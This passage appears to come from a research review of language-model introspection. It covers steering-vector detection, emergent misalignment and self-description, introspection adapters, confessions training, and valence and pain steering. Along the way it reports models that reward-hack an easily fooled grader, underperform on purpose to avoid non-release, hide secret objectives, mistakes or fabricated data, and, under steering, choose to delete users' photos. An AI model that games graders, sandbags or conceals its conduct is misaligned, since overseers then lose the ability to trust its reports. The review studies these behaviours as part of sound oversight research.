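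A researcher could also avoid most of the damage by starting from a different model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding a single trained vector to Gemma 3 27B greatly increased its detection of injected concepts without changing its weights. The researcher could run the PopQA test on that model too, although the added vector is itself a form of steering and might have its own side effects.

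Thompson and colleagues trained another version of Gemma 3 that would be suitable. They used the largest of the LoRA adapters they compared, because smaller ones made the model more likely to wrongly answer "yes" to unrelated questions during an injection. They also cite the PopQA result as a sign that this kind of detection would be of little use for self-control. They may be right, but the result is not strong evidence while damage remains a plausible explanation.

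### Report and failure on separate trials

The detection trials used questions about injected thoughts, whereas the PopQA trials used plain factual questions, so no single run in the study shows a model both detecting steering and failing to resist it.

The models may have had no information about the steering when they answered wrongly. A trained model would probably detect many of the wrong-answer vectors if asked, because the researchers made them in the same way as the concept vectors. But the two highest strengths in the PopQA test were higher than any used in training. The researchers also injected vectors during training only when the model had to answer a question about them, so the models may have learned to check for a vector only when asked.

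The models had learned only to report a steering vector, and the protocol includes no instruction to resist it. Such an instruction might have mattered a lot, since McKenzie and colleagues' Llama restarted about four times as often when they told it to get back on track.

A better trial would ask for the report and the answer in one prompt. The prompt would warn the model that someone may have altered its activations, then ask it to say whether it detects anything, answer a factual question and correct for any outside influence. The experimenter would have to add the vector again just before the answer, because the effect of a single injection might fade while the model writes its report. An accurate report followed by the steered wrong answer would be a case of monitoring without control, provided the same model answers correctly without steering.

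### Training a model to do both

Fonseca Rivera and Africa think closing the gap between detecting steering and resisting it will probably require training models to give correct answers despite an injected vector. If a model could learn this and still report injections accurately, the gap in their study would mainly be a result of what the training rewarded. If it became more resistant only as its reports got worse, the two abilities might require conflicting changes to the same parts of the network. They do not say which would happen.

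Worse reports could also have a cause other than competition. If a model cancelled a vector within a few layers, the later layers would have little to detect. The model might then answer the question correctly and say it noticed nothing, like the healthy people who corrected their hand movements without knowing it. An experimenter could check for this by measuring how much of the vector remains at each layer.

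Thompson and colleagues suggest training a model to control a concept and then testing whether it has become better at detecting one. They argue that in humans the need to control attention probably led to introspection, not the reverse. An improvement in detection would be evidence that the two abilities share something, even though training on detection did not noticeably improve control.

Other attempts at training have concentrated on one ability or the other. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trains small models to say which of ten sentences received an injected vector. Its training objective is

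L = −log p(i | prompt)

where i is the number of the altered sentence. This rewards the model for giving the right number and for nothing else. McKenzie and colleagues trained self-correction, but without steering the model during training.

In a forum post about their study, Fonseca Rivera and Africa say they struggled to keep models fluent while looking for a way to train "steering rejection". They explain that steering a model during training can affect the behaviour it learns. For example, a model that is always trained to resist steering towards owls might learn to avoid owls even when it is not being steered. They give no results for this training. They do not expect the gaps they found to persist in a sufficiently advanced model. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better, but the study contains no evidence of this.

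## Fine-tuned models that describe their own harmful behaviour

Betley, Bao and colleagues showed in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that language models can often describe habits they have learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on risky decisions or insecure code, using examples that showed the habit without stating it, and then asked the models about themselves with no examples in the prompt. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) gives "The code I write is insecure" as a typical answer.

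Earlier work suggests that this knowledge comes at least partly from the model itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it more accurately than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour.

When a model accurately describes a harmful habit but keeps it, it has failed to control itself only if it was trying to behave differently, and most of these models show no sign of trying.

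### Making GPT-4.1 harmful and then training it back

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects such as health or politics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models can describe this wider change too.

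They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, called full, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then "realigned" these copies by training them further on the same trivia with correct answers, or on coding tasks with secure solutions. Counting the three originals, this gave them 15 models, which they scored from 0 to 1 in three ways:

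- Harmfulness: each model responded ten times to each of 320 prompts designed to provoke prejudice, abuse or dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 rated the responses, and only the worst of the ten counted.
- Intentions: the model chose between two options in hypothetical situations, such as avoiding harm or accepting it to reach its goals. The score is the share of harmful choices.
- Self-assessment: the model judged whether it was harmless or harmful by choosing a word, giving a number and rating statements about itself. In a fourth version, the prompt said that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language it used. They averaged the four results.

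The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness and almost zero for both harmful intentions and self-assessed harmfulness. After training on wrong trivia, the averages were 0.71, 0.92 and 0.62, respectively. Training on insecure code had a weaker effect, with averages of 0.39, 0.19 and 0.36.

Across the 15 models, harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with self-assessment and 0.90 with intentions, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. These correlations are high partly because the original models are at the bottom of every ranking and the misaligned trivia models are at the top. For the six realigned models, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.4 between harmfulness and self-assessment, though six models are too few for a reliable estimate.

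### Calling oneself harmful without checking

A model could call itself harmful without having any information about its behaviour. The trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, so "evil" may simply have been their wrong answer to the question of whether they were good or evil. Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about six moral values, including care, loyalty and equality. The full-size trivia model reversed the original's leaning on all six, whichever way the original had leaned, as expected of a model that had learned to contradict its usual answers. But the smaller models reversed less cleanly, and this explanation does not fit the code models, which also rated themselves more harmful after training.

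Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, discuss another possibility, that training on bad advice makes the model act like a malicious character, which would naturally describe itself as malicious. The description would then be true, but the model would have produced it without inspecting anything. Vaugrante and colleagues likewise accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves this way without introspection. In Lindsey's terms, the descriptions are accurate but may not be grounded.

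### Why this is not yet a failure of control

The misaligned trivia models gave harmful answers, called themselves harmful, and chose the harmful option in 92 percent of the hypothetical situations. Their behaviour did not appear to conflict with any goal they had. Someone who admits to being rude and says they like it has not lost control of their manners. Claude, by contrast, kept writing 48 while objecting to it and trying to write 24.

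The full-size model trained on insecure code scored 0.59 for self-assessed harmfulness and 0.41 for actual harmfulness, but only 0.10 for harmful intentions. So it described itself as more harmful than harmless and nearly always said it would rather avoid harm, but it still gave harmful answers. If the three scores measure what they seem to measure, this is fairly close to monitoring without control.

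There are good reasons to doubt that these results show models reporting harmful behaviour they cannot correct. Models fine-tuned on code often produced random or irrelevant output, such as coding instructions, and the researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in two of the four self-assessment formats. A confused model could therefore score near the middle of the scale without having judged itself. A model's hypothetical choices may also have little influence on how it answers real questions. None of the prompts told the model to stop giving harmful answers, so the experiments did not show it trying to stop and failing. A better test would ask the model to describe its harmful behaviour, tell it to avoid that behaviour, and then score its next answers against those of the original GPT-4.1.

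### When self-assessment recovers faster than behaviour

Realignment worked well on the full-size trivia model. In the smaller models, self-descriptions improved much more than behaviour.

| Trivia model | Harmfulness, before and after realignment | Harmful intentions, before and after | Self-assessed harmfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 → 0.18 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
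| Mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.95 → 0.23 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.63 → 0.17 |

The nano model's self-reports seem to indicate that its harmful behaviour has been corrected, when that behaviour has barely changed. A developer who relied on these reports to check the repair would conclude that it had worked.

However, the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers, while a self-assessment presumably describes typical behaviour. If each answer to a prompt has the same probability p of being harmful, then

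P(at least one harmful answer in ten) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Suppose that realignment cuts p from 30 to 10 percent. The model's typical behaviour has improved greatly, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer falls only from 97 to 65 percent. A self-assessment that dropped by two thirds would be right, although it would appear to have dropped too far when compared with that share.

Scoring one randomly chosen answer per prompt would show how much of the mismatch this explains. The nano model's low self-assessment may be accurate. If it is not, the model is a case of inaccurate reporting. Either way, the nano model's case does not show that a model knows about its harmful behaviour and cannot stop it.

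### Models that disown their harmful answers

Weckauff and colleagues found models that described their own behaviour much less accurately. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it resembled more. One system was cautious, while the other, for example, considered gender equality unnecessary.

| Fine-tuning data | Chose the harmful system's description | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten |
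|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row "coherent" and the others "inverted". The same division appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. The researchers do not know which property of the data causes the division.

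The inverted models deny that the harmful behaviour is theirs, so they are closer to patients who deny their paralysis than to patients with an anarchic hand, who know what the hand is doing and object to it. The models fail to report their behaviour correctly and the behaviour continues, but there is no evidence either way about whether they could correct themselves if they knew.

They are not completely unaware, however. When Weckauff and colleagues asked them directly whether they were aligned, using the four formats from the GPT-4.1 study, the inverted models scored 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The results also depend on which behaviour the question is about. Bozoukov and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code usually reported this when asked about their code, whereas the two descriptions in Weckauff and colleagues' test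 were about social attitudes and harmful advice. A model might be able to report the narrow habit it learned from its training examples but not the wider one that emerged from it.

In a second test, the researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. When its own answer was very harmful, the financial-advice model chose it 99 percent of the time and the insecure-code model only 14 percent. The insecure-code model chose its mostly harmless answers 97 percent of the time. This seems to confirm the division, but the models may not have recognised their own writing. The alternative was always harmless when the real answer was harmful, and harmful when the real answer was mostly harmless, so a model could get these results by always choosing the less harmful text or always the more harmful one. Pairing two equally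 harmful answers would be a fairer test.

No model was good at judging its individual answers. Before answering a question, each predicted how harmful a judge would find its answer. The models overestimated the harm in harmless answers and underestimated it in harmful ones, and seeing the finished answer improved their estimates only a little. Even the coherent models, which described their general character correctly, could not reliably predict when an answer would be harmful, which a model would need to do to correct itself.

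Weckauff and colleagues also looked for the division in the models' activations. At each layer, they calculated one direction for harmful behaviour and another for self-assessed misalignment:

d(harm) = average h for harmful answers − average h for harmless answers

d(self) = average h when calling itself misaligned − average h when calling itself aligned

They scaled both directions to the same length. The cosine similarity between the two was close to zero in every model, and a probe trained on one kind of activation did not reliably work on the other. They suggest that the models represent harm and self-assessment separately, which would allow one to change without the other. But the coherent and inverted models both showed this pattern, so it cannot explain why only some models misdescribe themselves. The two sets of activations also came from quite different tasks, and most pairs of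 directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles.

Further training can change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour. When the researchers taught Qwen to claim consciousness and then trained it on bad advice, it rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the bad advice, but it was about equally harmful. The smaller GPT-4.1 models may have shown the reverse, a change in behaviour without a change in self-description.

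### Drawing out what a model does not volunteer

Some fine-tuned models may contain information about their habits without reporting it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA add-on to bring this information out. They started with hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single adapter, A, that made each copy describe its own habit:

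L(A) = −average of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the weight change that gave copy i its habit, xᵢ is a question about the copy's behaviour, and yᵢ is the correct description. Training adjusts only the adapter A, so Δᵢ does not change. A developer can therefore attach the adapter to get a report and remove it afterwards.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained not to reveal their hidden habits. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. This measure is generous because it ignores how many wrong descriptions came with the correct one. An automated investigator that had to identify the habit from the adapter's answers, with ten guesses per model, succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method.

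In a separate comparison of three sizes of Qwen3, the models described their habits less than 10 percent of the time without an adapter, and larger models did so no more often than smaller ones. With an adapter, the rate rose with model size, from 37.7 percent in the smallest to 77.3 percent in the largest.

The adapter was better at getting models to report individual habits than the reason behind them. One test model had learned 52 tricks for scoring well with an automated grader. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but even then it never reported that it was trying to score well with the grader.

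Given these results, a model's failure to report its behaviour is weak evidence that it lacks information about that behaviour. The results do not show whether the information was available to the model while it was acting. The adapter changes the model's weights, and may have created a connection between the habit and the report that the original model did not have.

### Training a model to admit what it was told to do

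Li and colleagues used only 770 short examples to train GPT-4.1 to be more forthcoming. In each, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then reported honestly whether its answer was true. They tested it on long tasks in which the prompt gave it a secret second objective, such as booking flights with only one airline even though that airline's flights cost far more.

When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having such an objective. The trained version nearly always admitted it, and rarely confessed to one it didn't have. The training changed what the model reported but did not make it less likely to carry out the objective. However, the objective came from instructions in the prompt, so the model only had to read them to report them. Li and colleagues found that it described what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded. They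 also caution that the method may not work for objectives a model has acquired in training, because the model may be unable to put them into words.

The method worked only when the model learned both to give wrong answers and to admit to them. When it learned only to admit to wrong answers that the researchers had placed in its turn, it revealed no details of the secret objectives. Training a model to admit to mistakes it didn't make apparently does little to make it admit to its own.

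### Confessions after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar method that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession covers what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts. A separate grader rewards the confession only for accuracy, and its contents don't affect the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore earn both rewards if it cheats in the answer and then admits it in the confession.

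In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as though the counts were exact. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That seems to be a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so it makes the method look better than the percentage of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on the research, breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, in which models make up facts.

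| *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*: hallucination tests | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore failed to confess about 7 percent of its hallucinations, and falsely confessed in about a fifth of the responses that contained none. It did less well in other evaluations. Across all 12, it confessed at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 and less than half in one. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to real confusion, for example when the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

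A model's confessions can become more accurate while its behaviour gets worse. OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate, but by the end of training it confessed to nearly all of its failures. This was again not a failure of control, because training rewarded both the cheating and the confessions.

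A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had broken a requirement instead of saying it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model rarely accused itself falsely even before this training. Part of the improvement may come from more thorough checking rather than greater honesty.

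Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. Barak and colleagues found that, in the missed confessions, the model usually admitted to giving wrong answers but not to its reason for doing so. They also point out that a model writing a confession can use its stored activations from the original answer, which an outside reader cannot, but they have not yet tested whether this helps. Having the model write confessions for another model's answers would be a good test, similar to Ferrara's comparison with an observer who sees only the text.

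OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, later also taught models to flag misbehaviour as it happens, without trying to change the misbehaviour itself. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports cases in which OpenAI's models still hid mistakes and made up data.

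Because a confession follows the answer it describes, the model can correct that answer only if it gets another attempt. Researchers could give the model its own confession and ask it to revise the answer. If it then wrote sentences of the right length, the original fault would look like a lack of effort or a bad incentive. If it kept writing sentences of the wrong length and reporting the error, while other evidence showed that it could count words, it would be much closer to a model that can report what is wrong but cannot correct it.

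## Models that act on an internal state they do not report

A model might also correct a disturbance without accurately reporting it. The best evidence comes from the open-weight model OLMo-2-32B, which Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered towards positive or negative states in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They gave the model a tool that switched the steering off. OLMo used the tool most often when the steering was negative, sometimes while writing that it had no experiences to describe.

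### A tool that switches off the steering

Valence is how good or bad a state is. To make a direction for it, Berg and Kaiser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 448 short first-person passages about four positive states, such as relief and serenity, and four negative ones, such as dread and frustration. They averaged OLMo's middle-layer activations over each group and took the difference, then removed the ten directions in which 96 neutral passages varied most:

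v = (I − UᵀU)(h̄₊ − h̄₋)

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the averages for the positive and negative passages, and the rows of U are the ten directions. Removing these directions makes it less likely that v reflects ordinary differences in style or subject. Adding v steers OLMo towards a positive state, and subtracting v steers it towards a negative one. Full strength was the strongest steering tested at which OLMo still wrote coherently.

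The researchers told OLMo that it was taking part in a "technical configuration session". After two ordinary turns, they announced an "adjustment" to its processing, without saying what the adjustment did, and steered OLMo for two turns. They then said that they had cleared the adjustment and offered three tools. One applied the adjustment to OLMo's next response, another cleared any adjustment from it, and the third only recorded a note. In each of the next eight rounds, they asked OLMo how things were going. From the second round on, they steered OLMo again without telling it, so the conversation usually gave it no reason to think there was anything to clear.

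| Steering during the round | Rounds in which OLMo called the clearing tool |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Random directions | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

The random vectors were as long as the valence vector, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the result. A tendency to undo steering in either direction along the valence vector does not explain it either, because OLMo rarely removed the positive steering. OLMo also showed no significant tendency to add positive steering. It applied the full-strength positive adjustment to itself in 13.5 percent of conversations, compared with 10 percent when no steering was involved.

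The controls leave open the possibility that OLMo called the tool because of its name, "reset_context". A negative vector makes a model more likely to write about things going wrong, and people reset systems that have gone wrong, so the vector could have made the word "reset" more likely too. Giving the tools meaningless names and letting OLMo learn by trial what each one did would help to rule this out. Berg and Kaiser also point out that this test does not separate the hidden effect of the steering from the effect of the more negative text OLMo had already written, and that they ran it on only one model.

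### What OLMo denied

In one published transcript, OLMo was steered at full negative strength. It wrote "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences", added that its functionality remained the same, and called the clearing tool in the same turn. The call removed the steering from the next response.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. OLMo had written much the same thing about feelings before anyone steered it, and a statement it makes with or without steering carries no information about the steering. The denial may also be true, since a model can have altered activations without having experiences. The remark about its functionality is closer to an inaccurate report, since the steering was changing its processing at the time.

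Berg and Kaiser say that OLMo frequently denied having any internal experience, but they did not ask it in each round whether an adjustment was active, or count how many of its resets came with a denial. The transcript therefore shows that a reset and a denial can occur together, but not how often OLMo corrected steering that it would have failed to report.

### Choosing a zone after the steering has stopped

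A second set of experiments removes the steered text as an explanation. The researchers had a model describe two imaginary places, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0", six times each, with no steering. They then ran the finished conversation through the model again and steered it only during the turns about one zone. Finally, with the steering off, they asked in which zone it would like to continue. The words were the same in every condition, so only the stored keys and values could carry the effect. They measured the preference as

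m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and compared it with the value for the same text without any steering. In one example, positive steering raised m from 1.78 to 3.53, which changes the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

Five of the seven models tested showed a robust effect. When the researchers asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in those five, so the steering had not simply made one zone's name more likely. Most models could still repeat the zones' descriptions accurately, which suggests that the steering changed how attractive a zone was more than what the models remembered about it. Vectors for contrasts such as indoor versus outdoor had smaller effects.

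But the steering seems to attach a value to the place, so the model may not be acting on a state of its own. When the researchers rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them, steering the model during her visits changed its own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits had. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

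OLMo's base model hardly showed the effect, which emerged mainly during direct preference optimization. The valence direction barely changed between these stages, so training seems to have taught the model to use a direction it already had. Macar and colleagues found that an OLMo model began to distinguish injected runs from clean ones only after this kind of training. Preference training may therefore contribute both to acting on a disturbance and to reporting one, but no one has tested both in the same OLMo checkpoints.

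### Injected pain that changes behaviour

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, made a direction for pain by comparing sentences about pain with controls about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other subjects. They count grief, humiliation and repeated failure as pain, along with physical pain. They then steered Qwen2.5-32B along this direction and had it choose between two buttons, neither of which had any real effect. The steered model chose to delete the user's photos instead of turning on a desk lamp in 83 percent of trials, and to delete its own weights instead of turning on the lamp in 88 percent. Without steering, the rates were 0 and about 1 percent, respectively.

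The steering changed the model's choices but did not lead it to correct anything. When one button offered to relieve the model's pain and the other did nothing, the steered model pressed the relief button in 56 percent of trials, compared with 86 percent without steering. On four of the harmful pairs, the researchers asked which button was better to press and, separately, which was worse. The steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 percent of the prompts. Its choices look more like impaired judgement than an attempt to escape a bad state.

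In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-32B and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, can report this state. Ferrara steered each model while it read an ordinary task and wrote its answer, then asked whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push, or nothing. Ferrara again used sham runs and matched random vectors. As a further control, the model reread its own steered answer with the vector removed, to show how much it could report from the text alone.

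The reports rarely beat these controls. Llama had the best result for pain among the smaller models, naming it in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Ferrara's results show that the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B's reports had little relation to its state or its behaviour.

| Qwen2.5-32B, under the pain vector unless stated | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes photos instead of turning on a lamp, without the vector | 0% |
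| Deletes photos instead of turning on a lamp | 80.2% |
| Probe distinguishes pain from sadness | 100% |
| Names pain when asked | 0% |
| Names pain after training to report it | 100% |

In a related button task, Ferrara asked for a report straight after each choice. The same model pressed a harmful button 373 times under the pain vector and never named pain or reported any change afterwards. The behaviour and the missing report come from the same trials, which makes this better evidence than most steering experiments provide. However, the steering partly made the model pick whichever option came first. The model chose to delete the user's files in 67.3 percent of trials when the researcher described that button first, but in only 9.4 percent when it came second.

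Ferrara also kept the vector on while the models answered the question. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9 percent of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 percent of reports, but it also found pain in 38.3 percent of neutral passages by "someone else", so the vector was biasing its judgements of other text too.

"Pain" may not be quite the right name for the state. When the vector was tested on Llama, the steered text often contained words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never words for physical pain. A model that answered "sadness" would arguably have been partly right. But the models mostly answered that nothing had changed, which is wrong whatever the vector is called.

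The model may not use the information that the probe finds. Rubin and colleagues could detect a trace of an altered sentence 256 tokens later even in networks that had learned nothing. The trained reports are also weak evidence that the ability existed before training, because they hardly extended beyond the training vectors. When Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B on six vectors and tested it on five others, it named the new ones in at most 6 percent of trials and always called sadness "pain".

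### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a signal much closer to an actual report in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a version of Qwen for programming. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange, then began its reply to a question about injected thoughts with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes". In an earlier account of the work, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, injecting "cat" raised that probability from 0.15 to 0.52 percent. In ordinary use the model would still answer "no" almost every time, so the difference would go unnoticed.

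To see where this small difference came from, they used the logit lens. A language model normally turns only its last layer's activations into word probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the model's final rescaling, W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers.

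They injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64. The "yes" began to emerge only around layer 48. The difference between injected and clean runs was greatest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent after an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

Earlier layers may not encode words in the same way as the last one, so the lens readings can be misleading and don't prove that the model knows the answer and then suppresses it. In vgel.me's measurements, "yes" also rose somewhat in the later layers when there had been no injection, and the final layers removed that too, so some of what they suppress is a false alarm.

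The signal contained information about the concept. When the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine, its answers under the best prompt carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the correct one. The model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". It answered with a number after the steering had stopped, so the vector could not have produced the answer simply by making the concept's name more likely.

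### How the prompt brings the signal out

Adding a document to the prompt made the model far more likely to report an injection. The document explained how stored keys and values carry information forward and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. It raised the model's average probability of answering "yes" after an injection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

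In the version presented at ICML, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues attribute this improvement to accurate information about introspection. That explanation is probably too simple, because the document helped even more when the rest of the prompt included the false claim that the researchers had changed the model's weights. Accuracy was highest, at 84 percent, when the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included meaningless filler text. The accurate question with the document gave about 70 percent, and chance was 50 percent. In the later version, the researchers describe the document only as an argument that AI introspection is possible.

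In Llama 3.3 70B, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, largely because the model reported an injection in 97 percent of clean runs. A prompt can make a model more willing to report an injection without making it better at telling whether one occurred.

The researchers also injected a direction for emergent misalignment, but they do not count the result as detection because the injection changed the model's answers to ambiguous control questions more than its reports. None of their experiments gave the model a way to act on what it detected, so they show that the model has information it does not normally report, but not that it can correct its behaviour without reporting the disturbance.

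### Whether denial is a trained habit

Many chat models routinely deny having inner states. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B about its state, it denied having one in all eight replies. After they fine-tuned it on 1,684 examples without such denials, none of its eight replies contained one. The habit may also affect how models act. In pilot tests without this fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model pressed a button in only about one trial in ten.

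The prompting results suggest that such habits hide some real detection, as does the rise in Gemma's detection rate after Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction. A control in Ferrara's pain study also supports this. At the highest steering strength, unsteered models that read the pain-steered answers as someone else's writing identified pain in 15 to 79 percent of them. When the models reread these answers as their own, again without the vector, and Ferrara asked about their own state, they reported pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials, even though the text contained evidence of it.

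Fine-tuning a model to stop denying feelings was not enough to make its reports accurate. After Ferrara did this to Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave a new stock answer under one wording. It reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90 percent of trials, including those with no vector, and never named pain.

A forced choice can also overcome a reluctance to report, as it does in blindsight. Ferrara made the two smaller models choose between pairs of states, with no option to say "nothing", and the pain vector did not make them choose pain more often. When Ferrara injected the vectors at an early layer, those for sadness, joy and the ocean shifted the models' choices towards the right answer, which shows that the method can reveal a hidden signal, but the pain vector still had no such effect. Ferrara leaves open whether the models have an unused route from this state to their words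 or no route.

A habit of denial therefore explains some of the missing reports, but probably not all of them. Ferrara's main prompts did not argue that introspection is possible, so it would be worth giving Ferrara's Qwen2.5-32B the document that helped the related coding model. If the model then named pain only when the vector was present, its earlier missing reports would look much more like the result of habit.

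### Why this is not yet a double dissociation

Claude kept writing 48 after calling it wrong, and Llama often announced a fresh start but did no better. By contrast, OLMo removed negative steering while saying its functionality was unchanged. Together these results resemble the two halves of a double dissociation, although they come from different tests in different models.

The tests differ most in what counts as a correction. Correcting was harder for Llama, which had to write good sentences while a vector interfered with every word. OLMo only had to call a tool, and the software then made the correction. Reporting was easier for Llama, which could read its own absurd advice about body positions. OLMo had to describe its internal processing, a subject on which it had a stock reply. These differences could produce both patterns even in two identical models.

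OLMo's resets are the only real candidate for correction without an accurate report, and they resemble the unnoticed hand movements of healthy people more than they resemble blindsight. The pain vector changed behaviour without helping the model to correct anything, and the zone choices involved no error to correct.

A proper test would use one model and one kind of steering. In each round, researchers would ask the model whether the steering was on and offer it a tool with a neutral name that removed the steering. They would then look for a double dissociation, meaning one change to the model that impaired its reports but not its use of the tool, and another that did the opposite. They could start with Gemma's gates, because restoring them during an injection makes Gemma much less likely to report it. If Gemma still used the tool just as often, the researchers would have found the first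 of the two changes.

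## Models that register an invented name and answer anyway

In the cases so far, an added vector or a round of training had disturbed the model. Even without such a disturbance, a model's behaviour may not reflect information in its activations. There is no country called Norlandia, but Gemma 2 2B often makes up an answer when asked "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that the model made up answers to about 70 percent of questions about invented things, although a probe on its activations separated invented names from real ones perfectly.

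### What the probe reads

The researchers trained the probe on 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 of 26 onwards, it ranked every invented name above every real one (an AUROC of 1.000). Simpler detectors also worked, with 88 percent accuracy using a single neuron and 83 percent using the length of the name's embedding. The embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before its first layer runs, so much of the difference is present before Gemma does any processing.

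The probe might therefore be detecting how unusual a name looks, which wouldn't show that Gemma represents the place as nonexistent. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separates obscure real names from famous ones almost perfectly. That shows the signal tracks familiarity, but obscure names are also rarer in the training text.

An experimenter can use the probe to read information from Gemma's activations, but this does not show that Gemma monitors that information or could report it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained a Gemma model to detect steering, and in that model a shared direction led to a verbal report. No one has shown this for invented names, and Galeone and colleagues did not ask Gemma whether Norlandia exists in their experiments.

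They tested whether Gemma's output depends on the signal by removing the signal from the activations. The model's prediction for the Norlandia question hardly changed, and the most likely next token was still "Nor". However, "Nor" could begin either "Norlandia's capital is" or "Norlandia is not a real country", so this is weak evidence that the signal has no effect on the answer.

### Two directions 83 degrees apart

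To explain why Gemma doesn't act on the signal, the researchers compared a direction that detects invented names with one that produces refusals. Both come from the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores, which has one row per token. The detection direction is the average row for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction is the average row for words such as "cannot" minus the average row for words such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

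Two unrelated directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, positive or negative. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so chance would give

1/√2304 = 1/48 ≈ 0.02

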